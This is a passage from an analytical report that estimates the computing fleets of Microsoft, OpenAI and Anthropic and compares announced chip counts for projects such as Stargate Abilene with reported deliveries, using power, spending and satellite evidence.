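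The limit is tighter for 2025, when Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion. On its October 2025 earnings call, Microsoft (2025) reported that roughly half of the latest quarter's spending went to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. If the same was true of the whole year, Microsoft spent about $55 billion on such equipment. Nvidia's data center revenue was around $200 billion, so Microsoft's share of that revenue is unlikely to have been much above a quarter. A 21% share would have required about three-quarters of the $55 billion. A separate Epoch AI model based on capital spending gives a share of about 18%.

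Microsoft's share is less certain for 2023. Nvidia's data center revenue was $47.5 billion in the year to January 2024, so DA Davidson's estimate of $4.5 billion would put Microsoft at only 9–10%. But the 150,000 H100s that Omdia estimates Microsoft bought in a single quarter of 2023 would have cost about that much. Epoch AI extends the analysts' 2024 shares back to 2023, with wider uncertainty. If the executive was right to endorse the lower figure, Epoch AI's estimate of Microsoft's early purchases is about double the true amount.

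### "Hundreds of thousands" at Fairwater

Fairwater is Microsoft's name for a group of very large AI data centers, the first in Wisconsin and Atlanta. In September 2025, Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* described the Wisconsin site as a single supercomputer connecting "hundreds of thousands of the latest NVIDIA GPUs". Much of the description was in the present tense, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the October earnings call that the site would go online in 2026.

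Microsoft's descriptions that November also varied. *Infinite scale* (2025) says the network "can integrate" hundreds of thousands of GB200s and GB300s, which is a design capacity. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes hundreds of thousands of Blackwells as already inside each Fairwater data center.

Microsoft was still filling the Atlanta site around then. *Satya Nadella* includes a tour of it by Patel, Nadella and Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business. Guthrie showed a section with no racks and declined to say how many racks a section holds or how many sections the building has.

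In October 2025, Microsoft gave a more precise count for a cluster already in production, "more than 4,600 NVIDIA GB300 NVL72". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, so the phrase literally means more than 330,000 GPUs, but Lockwood gives the actual size as 64 racks, or 4,608 GPUs. Microsoft also announced a goal of hundreds of thousands of GB300 GPUs across its data centers. The cluster's 4,608 GPUs are about 2% of 200,000, the smallest number that "hundreds of thousands" could reasonably mean.

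The phrase is too vague to add to a total, since it could mean anything from 200,000 to 900,000 Blackwells, or 0.5 to 2.3 million H100e. The timing also matters. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the Wisconsin site would open its first phase in March 2026 and be complete by September 2027, with about 5 million H100e. Mujtaba's *Microsoft’s Fairwater AI Datacenter Goes Live Early* reports that Nadella announced in 2026 that the site was going live ahead of schedule, but the article gives no number of installed chips.

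Outside estimates of Microsoft's other sites account for only a small part of its purchases. SemiAnalysis puts about 130,000 GPUs in four Arizona buildings, which Microsoft filled between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of Microsoft's share implies that the company bought more than a million Hoppers and Blackwells over roughly the same period.

### Nadella's remark about idle chips

On the BG2 podcast in late 2025, host Brad Gerstner asked Nadella and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether they agreed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that there would be no glut of computing power in the next two to three years. Nadella replied that the biggest problem was getting power and finishing buildings near it fast enough. Otherwise, he said, "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" that he couldn't plug in. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough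 electricity* quotes him as adding, "In fact, that is my problem today." He said he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for equipment.

TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reported that Nadella had said Microsoft "has" such chips, leaving out his "may". His next sentence makes this reading reasonable but not certain, because its "that" could refer to either the unused chips or the shortage of buildings.

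On the October earnings call, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that for several years the company hadn't really been short of GPUs but had been "short the space or the power" for them. That could mean Microsoft had chips in a warehouse or was holding back orders.

If Microsoft did have idle chips, estimates based on purchases would still correctly count the chips it owned but would overstate how many it could use. The usual correction for deployment lag would be too small if those chips sat unused for longer than average.

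### How many chips could have been waiting

Nobody outside Microsoft has counted its idle chips, but their possible number can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025 equaled between one-seventh and one-quarter of the Nvidia computing power that each of the four largest hyperscalers owned. Microsoft was the biggest buyer, so it probably owned about seven times as much as xAI, or 3.9 million H100e.

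Some of those chips would have been idle even with plenty of power, because new chips normally take time to deploy. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft needed about 90 days in Atlanta "between when we get it and to hand off to a real workload". If Microsoft's stock of compute tripled during 2025, as the world's did, a lag of one quarter would leave 24% of it, or about 900,000 H100e, not yet running.

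If a shortage of powered buildings doubled the lag to two quarters (the top of Epoch AI's range), 42% would not be running. The additional 18% is about 700,000 H100e, or 280,000 Blackwell GPUs. That would be a very large stock for one company but only about 3.5% of the computing power sold worldwide by then. This estimate is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because it assumes the shortage delayed the whole fleet by a full extra quarter.

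### Whether buyers can afford to wait

The main argument against a large stock of idle chips is its cost. Epoch AI reasons that CoreWeave would have had billions of dollars of hardware earning nothing if it had bought a full quarter's chips in advance. For this reason, and because CoreWeave reported faster installation, Epoch AI assumes that the company's lag fell to about five weeks by the end of 2025.

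Epoch AI assumes that a Blackwell GPU rents for about $3 an hour and is in use 80% of the time. On those assumptions, keeping one in storage for three months costs about $5,200 in lost rent, or 12–16% of the chip's price. For 280,000 GPUs, worth $9–12 billion, the loss would be about $1.5 billion per quarter.

Microsoft could bear this more easily than CoreWeave because it had $25.7 billion of free cash flow in the quarter before Nadella's remark. It might also prefer to accept chips early if refusing them meant losing its place in Nvidia's queue. But both executives gave reasons not to buy too soon. Nadella told Patel that he didn't want to get stuck with a huge number of chips from one generation, because Nvidia was releasing new ones so quickly. Hood told analysts that equipment such as GPUs "doesn't come into play until the contracts start happening", so Microsoft could wait to see whether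 customers were ready.

Cost is therefore a good reason to doubt that Microsoft would deliberately store chips for many months. It is weaker evidence against an accidental delay, because Microsoft has to order chips before it knows exactly when a building will be ready. Microsoft could plausibly have a temporary backlog of tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but not one that kept growing.

### What Microsoft has said since

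Microsoft (2026) later said on its July 2026 earnings call that it had cut "dock-to-live" times for new GPUs in its largest regions by nearly 50% over the previous fiscal year. "Dock-to-live" presumably means the time from a GPU's arrival at a data center until it is running. If so, the measure would exclude any time the GPU had already spent in a warehouse elsewhere.

Hood said on the same call that demand still exceeded supply and that Microsoft could "late bind" its more expensive components, meaning commit to them late in a project. Short-lived assets had risen to about two-thirds of the quarter's $41 billion in capital spending. That rise would be expected if Microsoft was filling buildings it had already paid for, although rising component prices also contributed.

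Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity that quarter, enough for about 480,000 Blackwells if all of it was IT power for AI. But Microsoft's capacity also serves ordinary cloud computing, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, noted that officials gave no new breakdown. The figure of 300,000 Maia chips that The Next Web (2026) reported in August doesn't provide that breakdown either, because the chips were still only planned and would be in addition to the company's Nvidia GPUs.

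Microsoft's capital spending in the following quarter was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). The shortfall doesn't show how many chips Microsoft bought, because capital spending also includes some data center leases, whose timing varies.

Power shortages can also stop a project before any chips arrive. Microsoft had planned to use a cluster of 23,040 Blackwell GPUs in Loughton, England, which the neocloud Nscale was due to deliver in early 2027. Lockwood records that Microsoft canceled the project in October 2026 because Nscale couldn't get power to the site before 2030. An analyst who had included the cluster in a 2027 forecast would now have to remove it.

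## OpenAI: a fleet reported in gigawatts

OpenAI usually describes its computing capacity in gigawatts. But in a post on X on July 20, 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, forecast "well over 1 million GPUs brought online" by the end of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman teases 100 million GPU scale for OpenAI* (2025) compared this with the roughly 200,000 H100s that xAI was using and concluded that OpenAI would have five times the power. That would be true only if the two companies' chips were equally fast, and Altman didn't name the chips he was counting. He also didn't make clear whether the million included GPUs already running.

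The best evidence on his forecast came six months later, when *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and "~1.9" in 2025. OpenAI's chart of these numbers, which Epoch AI reproduces, is labeled "Ending GW", so they are year-end figures. The last bar is marked "2025E", presumably for "estimated", and may have been partly a forecast. But OpenAI gave investors the same 1.9 gigawatts in April 2026, when it should have known the actual number.

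The early figures are less precise than they look. Friar wrote that compute had grown 9.5-fold in two years, which is 1.9 divided by 0.2. Since 0.2 could be rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25, the real growth could have been from 7-fold to 13-fold. Epoch AI measured the bars on the chart to look for more exact values, but the bar heights matched the rounded labels.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100e

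To convert OpenAI's gigawatts into computing power, an analyst has to know which chips it uses. OpenAI mostly used Nvidia chips in 2025 and reportedly rents them on multi-year contracts, so older chips stay in its fleet as new ones arrive. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had recently sold outside China. For example, if Nvidia had sold equal numbers of 1,500-watt and 1,000-watt chips, Epoch AI would assign 60% of OpenAI's new power to the 1,500-watt chips.

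The whole calculation has these steps:

| Step | Central value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power that OpenAI disclosed | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| IT power or facility power | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| **IT power** | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Deployment lag | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| Computing equipment outside the AI servers | × 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
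| **Computing power** | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so the true figure could be up to 50 megawatts higher or lower. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the figure refers to IT power. In the other 10% of cases, it divides the figure by a number usually between 1.1 and 1.7 to remove cooling and other building loads. The accuracy factor allows for mistakes in OpenAI's records.

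Each GPU's share of its server's power is 1,275 watts for an H100 or H200 and 1,833 for a GB200. Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.14 brings these to 1,453 and 2,090 watts. (CoreWeave's figures for its own fleet offer a check on the first number.)

Epoch AI's model implies that OpenAI had about 1.48 Hopper GPUs for every Blackwell GPU at the end of 2025.

- 1.48 Hoppers and one GB200 need 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 = 4,240 watts.
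- Together they supply 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e.
- One megawatt is therefore enough for about 945 H100e, and 1,950 megawatts for 1.84 million.

This is 6% above Epoch AI's result, probably in large part because the short version leaves out OpenAI's remaining A100s, which provide much less computing power per watt. It also treats GB300s as GB200s, although GB300s use slightly more power.

### Which assumption matters most

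The next table varies one input at a time across its 90% interval and holds the others at their central values. The range for the deployment lag uses Epoch AI's estimate of its effect, and the other ranges are calculated proportionally from the inputs.

| Input | Resulting estimate for OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Rounding | 1.71 to 1.77 million H100e |
| IT power or facility power | 1.28 to 1.85 million |
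| Accuracy of OpenAI's figure | 1.51 to 2.01 million |
| Deployment lag | 1.44 to 2.02 million |
| Equipment outside the AI servers | 1.47 to 1.98 million |

Rounding hardly matters. The power definition and the deployment lag have the widest effects, and the power definition could lower the estimate the most.

OpenAI's gigawatts presumably describe working data centers, so Epoch AI doesn't need to subtract chips waiting for installation, as it does for Google and Meta. The lag still affects which chips the data centers contain. If the lag is short, more of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were Blackwells, which provide about 75% more computing power per megawatt than Hoppers.

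OpenAI's mix of chips could also differ from Nvidia's average sales, and Epoch AI doesn't give a separate range for this. Blackwells use about half of the power in the simplified version. If they used 60%, the estimate would rise by about 6%. A higher share is plausible because a large new customer may get more of the newest chips than average. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company's site in Abilene, Texas, runs GB200s.

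Epoch AI reads 1.9 gigawatts as IT power because technology companies more often quote IT power, and because the other reading would give OpenAI "surprisingly low" computing power of just over 1 million H100e. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because the figure is that low only if 1.74 million is divided by 1.7, the top of Epoch AI's range. Dividing by 1.4, its usual factor for smaller operators, gives 1.24 million, and dividing by 1.2, its factor for the largest ones, gives 1.45 million, neither of which is obviously too low.

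### The cloud-spending check

OpenAI rents its chips, so its cloud spending provides another way to estimate how many it uses. Press reports put that spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate OpenAI's spending rate at the end of each year, then divides that rate by the price of computing power at the time.

| End of year | From power | From cloud spending |
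|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 H100e (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 H100e (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The two estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%. For 2024, the spending estimate is 32% higher.

Prices may explain the gap in 2024. If OpenAI's spending grew at a constant rate, its annual rate was about $10 billion at the end of 2024 and $24 billion at the end of 2025. Renting 384,000 H100e for $10 billion a year comes to about $3 per H100e-hour, while one-year rentals of an H100 had fallen to the low $2s by the end of 2024. But $3 was normal in 2023, and OpenAI may still have been paying under contracts from that year. It may also have spent part of the money on storage or other services, or its spending may have risen mainly toward the end of 2025, in which case the rate at the end of 2024 was below $10 billion. Rounding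 explains little of the gap, since even an unrounded figure of 0.65 gigawatts would raise the estimate only to about 416,000 H100e.

Power and spending are largely separate evidence, so their agreement for 2025 makes a twofold error unlikely, but the 2024 result suggests that the very close match is partly luck. The agreement also doesn't establish whether OpenAI meant IT power or facility power by 1.9 gigawatts, because the spending interval includes 1.24 million H100e, the estimate for facility power. The 2024 figures slightly favor IT power, because treating 0.6 gigawatts as facility power would lower an estimate that already looks low.

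Nvidia's annual report is a third, much looser check. Nvidia disclosed that an "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for naming large customers, but Nvidia didn't specify a threshold. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of the 13 million that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

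### Whether OpenAI reached a million GPUs

Altman forecast a number of GPUs, so the H100e estimate doesn't directly test his claim. The simplified calculation implies about 680,000 Hoppers and 460,000 Blackwells, or 1.14 million GPUs. Whether that total meets his forecast depends on what he was counting.

| Reading of the forecast | Estimate for the end of 2025 | More than 1 million? |
|---|---|---|
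| GPUs in operation | 1.1 million | Yes |
| The same, if 1.9 GW is facility power | 0.8 million | No |
| GPUs added during 2025 | 0.7 million | No |
| Each Blackwell counted as two dies | 1.6 million | Yes |
| H100 equivalents | 1.7 million | Yes |

On the first reading, which is the most natural, OpenAI probably met the forecast, though 1.1 million only weakly fits "well over" a million. The margin is also small compared with the uncertainty. If the IT power was exactly 1.9 gigawatts, it could run 1.3 million Hopper GPUs but only about 900,000 Blackwells. Moving to the newer, faster chips therefore made it harder for OpenAI to reach a million with the same electricity.

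Altman could have been counting dies, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang did a few months later, which would make the forecast much easier to meet.

### Who owns the chips

Friar described OpenAI's approach as "partnering rather than owning". In 2025 OpenAI rented chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so estimates of what those companies own already include OpenAI's fleet. Adding its 1.74 million H100e to the roughly 20 million sold worldwide would make the total almost 9% too high.

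Some chips could be counted three times, in CoreWeave's fleet, Microsoft's capacity and OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's filings that Microsoft provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

OpenAI's figure is still useful for estimating one developer's share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's share of the chips in operation at the end of 2025 was 10–15%. The range mostly reflects uncertainty about the total in operation worldwide.

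It is less clear whether OpenAI's fleet includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from these services but didn't pay for the chips and couldn't move them to research. OpenAI's power and spending figures probably both leave these chips out, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the omission.

In May 2026, Epoch AI thought these extra chips might add around 25% to OpenAI's total, with 50% as an upper bound. By September, 25% was its high estimate, or about 435,000 H100e. Whether the chips count as OpenAI's is partly a matter of definition, and OpenAI's claim to them has weakened because it has received no share of that revenue since renegotiating its agreement with Microsoft in April 2026.

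### OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic

Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reported that OpenAI sent its investors a memo in April 2026 with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI gave its own 2025 figure as 1.9 gigawatts and estimated 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI was claiming a structural lead while both companies prepared to go public. OpenAI therefore had a reason to play down Anthropic's capacity, and it could only estimate a rival's data centers from outside.

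Reported spending makes Anthropic look even smaller relative to OpenAI. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, while 1.4 gigawatts is 74% of OpenAI's power. If Anthropic had also had 42% as much power as OpenAI, it would have had only 0.8 gigawatts.

Evidence from individual data centers favors OpenAI's higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had over 600 megawatts of IT power in late 2025. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e, which would need roughly 265 megawatts if the chips were Trainium2s. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably the main user there. The two sites alone would account for more than 0.8 gigawatts, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and Google TPUs elsewhere.

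Anthropic's spending also seems to have risen late in the year, based partly on its prospectus, which became public in October 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives $8.9 billion for the first half, so the first quarter cost about $3.3 billion, or $13 billion at an annual rate. Allowing for growth during the quarter, Anthropic was probably spending about $12 billion a year at the end of December, roughly half of OpenAI's $24 billion.

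Cheaper chips and differences in accounting could explain the remaining gap. Epoch AI converts Anthropic's power into 1.19 million H100e (90% interval 842,000 to 1.72 million), or 68% of OpenAI's computing power. If Anthropic was paying half as much as OpenAI, each unit of computing power cost it about a quarter less. This is plausible because Amazon's and Google's own chips are generally cheaper than Nvidia's.

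OpenAI's estimate therefore seems reasonable for 2025, even though OpenAI had an incentive to give a lower one. But there is little independent confirmation of the exact figure of 1.4 gigawatts. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, gives the same number but may be repeating the memo. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

The two companies' totals also cover slightly different things. Anthropic pays for the computing power when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to its models, so Epoch AI includes those chips in Anthropic's total and estimates that they make up roughly 10% of it. Without them, Anthropic's total would fall to about 61% of OpenAI's.

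OpenAI was less generous in its forecasts for its rival Anthropic, which it expected to have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later. By October, Parekh was giving figures of 5 and 9.5 gigawatts for the same dates. Bias may have contributed to the low forecasts, but Anthropic also signed large new agreements after OpenAI sent the memo, including the lease of Colossus 1 in May.

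### What the companies have disclosed since

OpenAI's announcements in 2026 have mostly concerned future capacity. On April 29, OpenAI reported that it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, with more than 3 gigawatts added in 90 days. "Secured" capacity can include data centers that don't exist yet, so this figure can't extend the series that ended at 1.9 gigawatts. In July, Friar returned to the subject in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), but gave no new total for power in use.

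In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 level. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that OpenAI's computing power will more than triple, since newer chips provide more for the same money. OpenAI also raised its longer-term projection of compute spending by more than 40% in about five months, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

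A public prospectus could eventually provide firmer figures. OpenAI has filed for a share offering, but the filing is confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, reports that investors now expect the sale in 2027.

Anthropic's fleet size remains uncertain even with official spending figures. The $5.6 billion in its prospectus for the second quarter would rent about 1.7 million H100e at $1.50 an hour, but only 1 million at $2.50. The lower number is below Epoch AI's estimate for the previous December, so we can't tell from spending alone whether the fleet grew. Epoch AI notes that rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic may also be paying extra for Colossus.

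Future commitments are harder still to convert. Forlini puts Anthropic's at $542–567 billion, and some last up to 20 years. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that $321.4 billion of leases hadn't started by June 30. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year, so most of this capacity will appear in other companies' accounts.

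OpenAI's next power figure will be harder to convert than the 1.9 gigawatts, because Nvidia's sales will be a poorer guide to OpenAI's fleet. It has agreed to use AMD's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and a custom chip from Broadcom. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI added a six-year deal for 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X chips in November 2026. That is almost a quarter of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so analysts will need to know when each type of chip starts running and how much power it uses.

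## Stargate and national projects: counts announced before construction

Much of OpenAI's future capacity depends on Stargate, a program of very large data centers that President Donald Trump announced in January 2025. OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX planned to spend up to $500 billion on it. Several governments have since announced similar national projects, often with a chip count. Most of these counts were announced before the buildings existed. The first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, allows the best comparison between an announced count and later deliveries, because Oracle owns the chips there and has reported its deliveries to investors.

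### The $40 billion order

On May 23, 2025, the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips for Abilene, according to Reuters' *Oracle to buy $40 billion of Nvidia chips* (2025). PYMNTS's *Oracle to Buy $40 Billion Worth of Nvidia Chips* adds that Oracle would buy 400,000 GB200s and lease their computing power to OpenAI, and that the site would be fully operational, with 1.2 gigawatts of power, by mid-2026.

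An order of 400,000 chips for $40 billion works out to $100,000 per chip. Epoch AI objects that GB200 racks, including networking, typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU, so the order should have cost about $20 billion. Google had reportedly ordered the same number of GB200s by August 2024 for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each.

The high price per chip could be explained by what was counted as a chip. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) describes each of the 400,000 chips as a superchip with two GPUs. If that is right, Oracle was buying 800,000 GPUs at $50,000 each, which is close to the normal price.

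Abilene wouldn't have enough power for 800,000 GPUs. Each GPU there needs about 2,060 watts of IT power, so 800,000 would need 1.65 gigawatts, and the whole site has only 1.2 gigawatts, including power for cooling. Crusoe (2025), the developer, had planned eight buildings with up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" each. Crusoe must have meant 50,000 GPUs rather than racks, which would give the eight buildings a total of up to 400,000 GPUs.

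The chip count therefore makes sense as a number of GPUs, but $40 billion is too much for that many. Epoch AI suggests that the figure might include an expansion of the site or equipment other than computers. The other equipment can't explain the figure by itself, because Epoch AI estimates that the complete campus, including the buildings, cost only $31.2 billion. Oracle's capital spending for all its customers was also only about $35 billion in the four quarters through November 2025. An analyst who divided the $40 billion by a typical GPU price would have counted at least twice as many GPUs as the site can hold.

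Another early count was too low. Lockwood records that Abilene was expected to have 64,000 B200s by 2026, but Oracle passed that number before the end of 2025.

### What arrived at Abilene

The table converts each figure into GPUs, H100e and a share of the 400,000. It uses about 2.55 H100e per GPU, the ratio in Epoch AI's record of the site.

| Date | Blackwell GPUs | H100e | Share of 400,000 | Basis |
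|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Press report of the order |
| September 2025 | 50,000 | 127,000 | 13% | Satellite images and announcements |
| December 2025 | 96,000 | 245,000 | 24% | Chips received |
| February 2026 | 99,000 | 252,000 | 25% | Calculated from later deliveries |
| June 2026 | 168,000 | 428,000 | 42% | Share of capacity delivered |
| September 2026 | 300,000 | 764,000 | 75% | Share of capacity delivered |
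| November 2026 | 400,000 | 1.02 million | 100% | Projection, not confirmed |

The first racks arrived in June 2025. In a fact sheet dated September 23, Oracle (2025) reported that one building was running and that the other seven would be complete in mid-2026. A week later, Crusoe announced that the two-building first phase was "live". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts only one building at that point, because a satellite image from September 26 shows trucks and construction equipment still around the second.

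How long the first phase took depends on which account is right. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* uses Crusoe's date and gives both buildings a construction time of 12 months, the shortest Cleanview had measured. If work on the second building started in late December, as Epoch AI estimates, it took about 15 months.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that Abilene had 100,000 Blackwells by September 2025, twice as many as in its current record, and used that number to check its estimate of Oracle's purchases. With the lower number, about a quarter of Oracle's new chips went to Abilene instead of half. The estimate of Oracle's purchases is still plausible, but Abilene is now weaker evidence for it, because Oracle could have bought far fewer chips and still filled one building.

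In December, Oracle told investors that Abilene had received more than 96,000 GB200 GPUs, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle Delivers Big AI Numbers* (2025). That is nearly enough for two buildings, the second of which became fully operational on December 24, according to Epoch AI.

The largest error came in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI estimated that four of the eight buildings at Abilene were running by March, with about 510,000 H100e. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on April 17, repeated that estimate. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts was operational there, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI halved its estimate the same day and moved its expected date for the next two buildings to late May.

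Satellite images had contributed to the mistake. In images from March 24, the third and fourth buildings looked complete, though fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. This rule gives too early a date for a building that lacks only working chips.

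Oracle's later figures support the lower estimate. In June, Oracle reported that it had delivered 42% of Abilene's capacity, equivalent to 168,000 GPUs. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said in September that it had delivered 131,000 GPUs there in the latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. The previous quarter's deliveries were therefore about 69,000. Subtracting them from 168,000 leaves about 99,000 delivered by the end of February, or two buildings' worth.

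The same numbers confirm that 400,000 was the planned total for the whole site. Adding 131,000 to 168,000 gives 299,000 GPUs, and Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings and 75% of the total capacity, which would be 300,000 of 400,000 GPUs. If the site were meant to hold 800,000, Oracle would have delivered only 37% of them.

### The campus in late 2026

At least 300,000 GPUs are in place at Abilene, if Epoch AI is right that Oracle uses "delivered to the customer" to mean installed and ready to use. Magouyrk also said that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there, which is good evidence that a large part of the site works.

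The last 100,000 are less certain. Epoch AI counts them from November 1, which brings the site to 1.02 million H100e and 824 megawatts of IT power, but it has no direct confirmation, and the latest satellite image is from July. Epoch AI reasoned that the eighth building looked in March about as the third had in September, and that the third had started operating seven months later. But its timeline now has the third building starting in late May, eight months after September, so the same reasoning would give late November for the eighth.

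Oracle's own schedule also pointed to the autumn. In June it promised another 35% of the capacity within 90 days and the rest in the following quarter, according to Converge Digest. It then delivered 33%. On the September call, it gave no date for the last two buildings.

Abilene is running about five months behind its original date of mid-2026, when fewer than half of the chips were in place. As late as November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the site would pass one gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. Six buildings use only about 0.9 gigawatts, so the site hadn't reached that level by September.

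The delay is modest for a project of this size, but anyone who counted the chips when the order became public would have had about 300,000 GPUs too many at the end of 2025, or 765,000 H100e. That is only about 4% of the world total, but it is more than Epoch AI thinks Oracle bought from Nvidia in the first three quarters of that year.

### From one campus to nine gigawatts

The rest of Stargate is much less advanced. In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of additional capacity. Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and Oracle’s $300B Stargate Deal* puts the investment at around $300 billion and the start at "later this decade". In September, the two companies named three new sites, which they said could provide over 5.5 gigawatts together with Abilene and an expansion next to it.

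The 5.5 gigawatts is mostly the same capacity as the 4.5, plus Abilene's original 1.2 gigawatts. Adding the two announced figures would give 10 gigawatts, nearly twice the actual plan.

By April 2026, Epoch AI had counted seven US sites with more than 9 gigawatts planned. Two months later, The Next Web reported nearly 7 gigawatts. The two figures could describe roughly the same plans, with power measured differently. Epoch AI's site figures add up to about 9.6 gigawatts of facility power, which is typically about 1.3 times IT power. The same sites would therefore have about 7.4 gigawatts of IT power, much closer to The Next Web's figure. Developers don't report capacity consistently, so Epoch AI had to convert some of their figures. Vantage, for example, gives 1.4 gigawatts of IT power for its site in Shackelford County, Texas, which Epoch AI counts as 2.0 gigawatts of facility power.

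Only Abilene was running, with about 0.3 gigawatts of facility power, or 3% of the planned total, according to the figure corrected on April 22. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still showed no working capacity at the second Texas site. In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed the New Mexico site as under construction.

Oracle's schedule for these sites is easy to misread because "delivery" can refer to a building or to computing capacity. In its 2025 fact sheet, Oracle gave the second half of 2026 for delivery of the first building at Shackelford, which is when the developer hands the finished building to Oracle. Oracle expects to start delivering computing capacity to its customer there in the first half of 2027. It expects to start delivering capacity in New Mexico in the same period, and in Michigan and Wisconsin in the second half of 2027.

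Some plans have already changed. OpenAI and Oracle had considered adding 600 megawatts next to Abilene, but OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took a 900-megawatt campus on the adjacent land. Its first building should come online by mid-2027, according to Converge Digest. An analyst who added Microsoft's campus without removing OpenAI's expansion would overstate the capacity planned for the site.

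MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Oracle also delayed several of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028. This is compatible with Oracle's later schedule if the 2028 dates are for completion, since the 2027 dates in that schedule are only for the first deliveries.

### Letters of intent, staged deals and orders

OpenAI's agreements with chip makers are larger still, and some are much more binding than others. In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent, which records what two parties hope to agree on, for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. In its next quarterly report, Nvidia warned investors that it might never reach a final agreement.

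In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying 6 gigawatts of AMD chips in stages over several years, beginning with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price. OpenAI earns these shares in portions as it buys more chips and as AMD's share price rises. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep buying, but the first gigawatt is much more certain than the sixth.

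The same month, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans for 10 gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2029. They had signed a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before the full contract.

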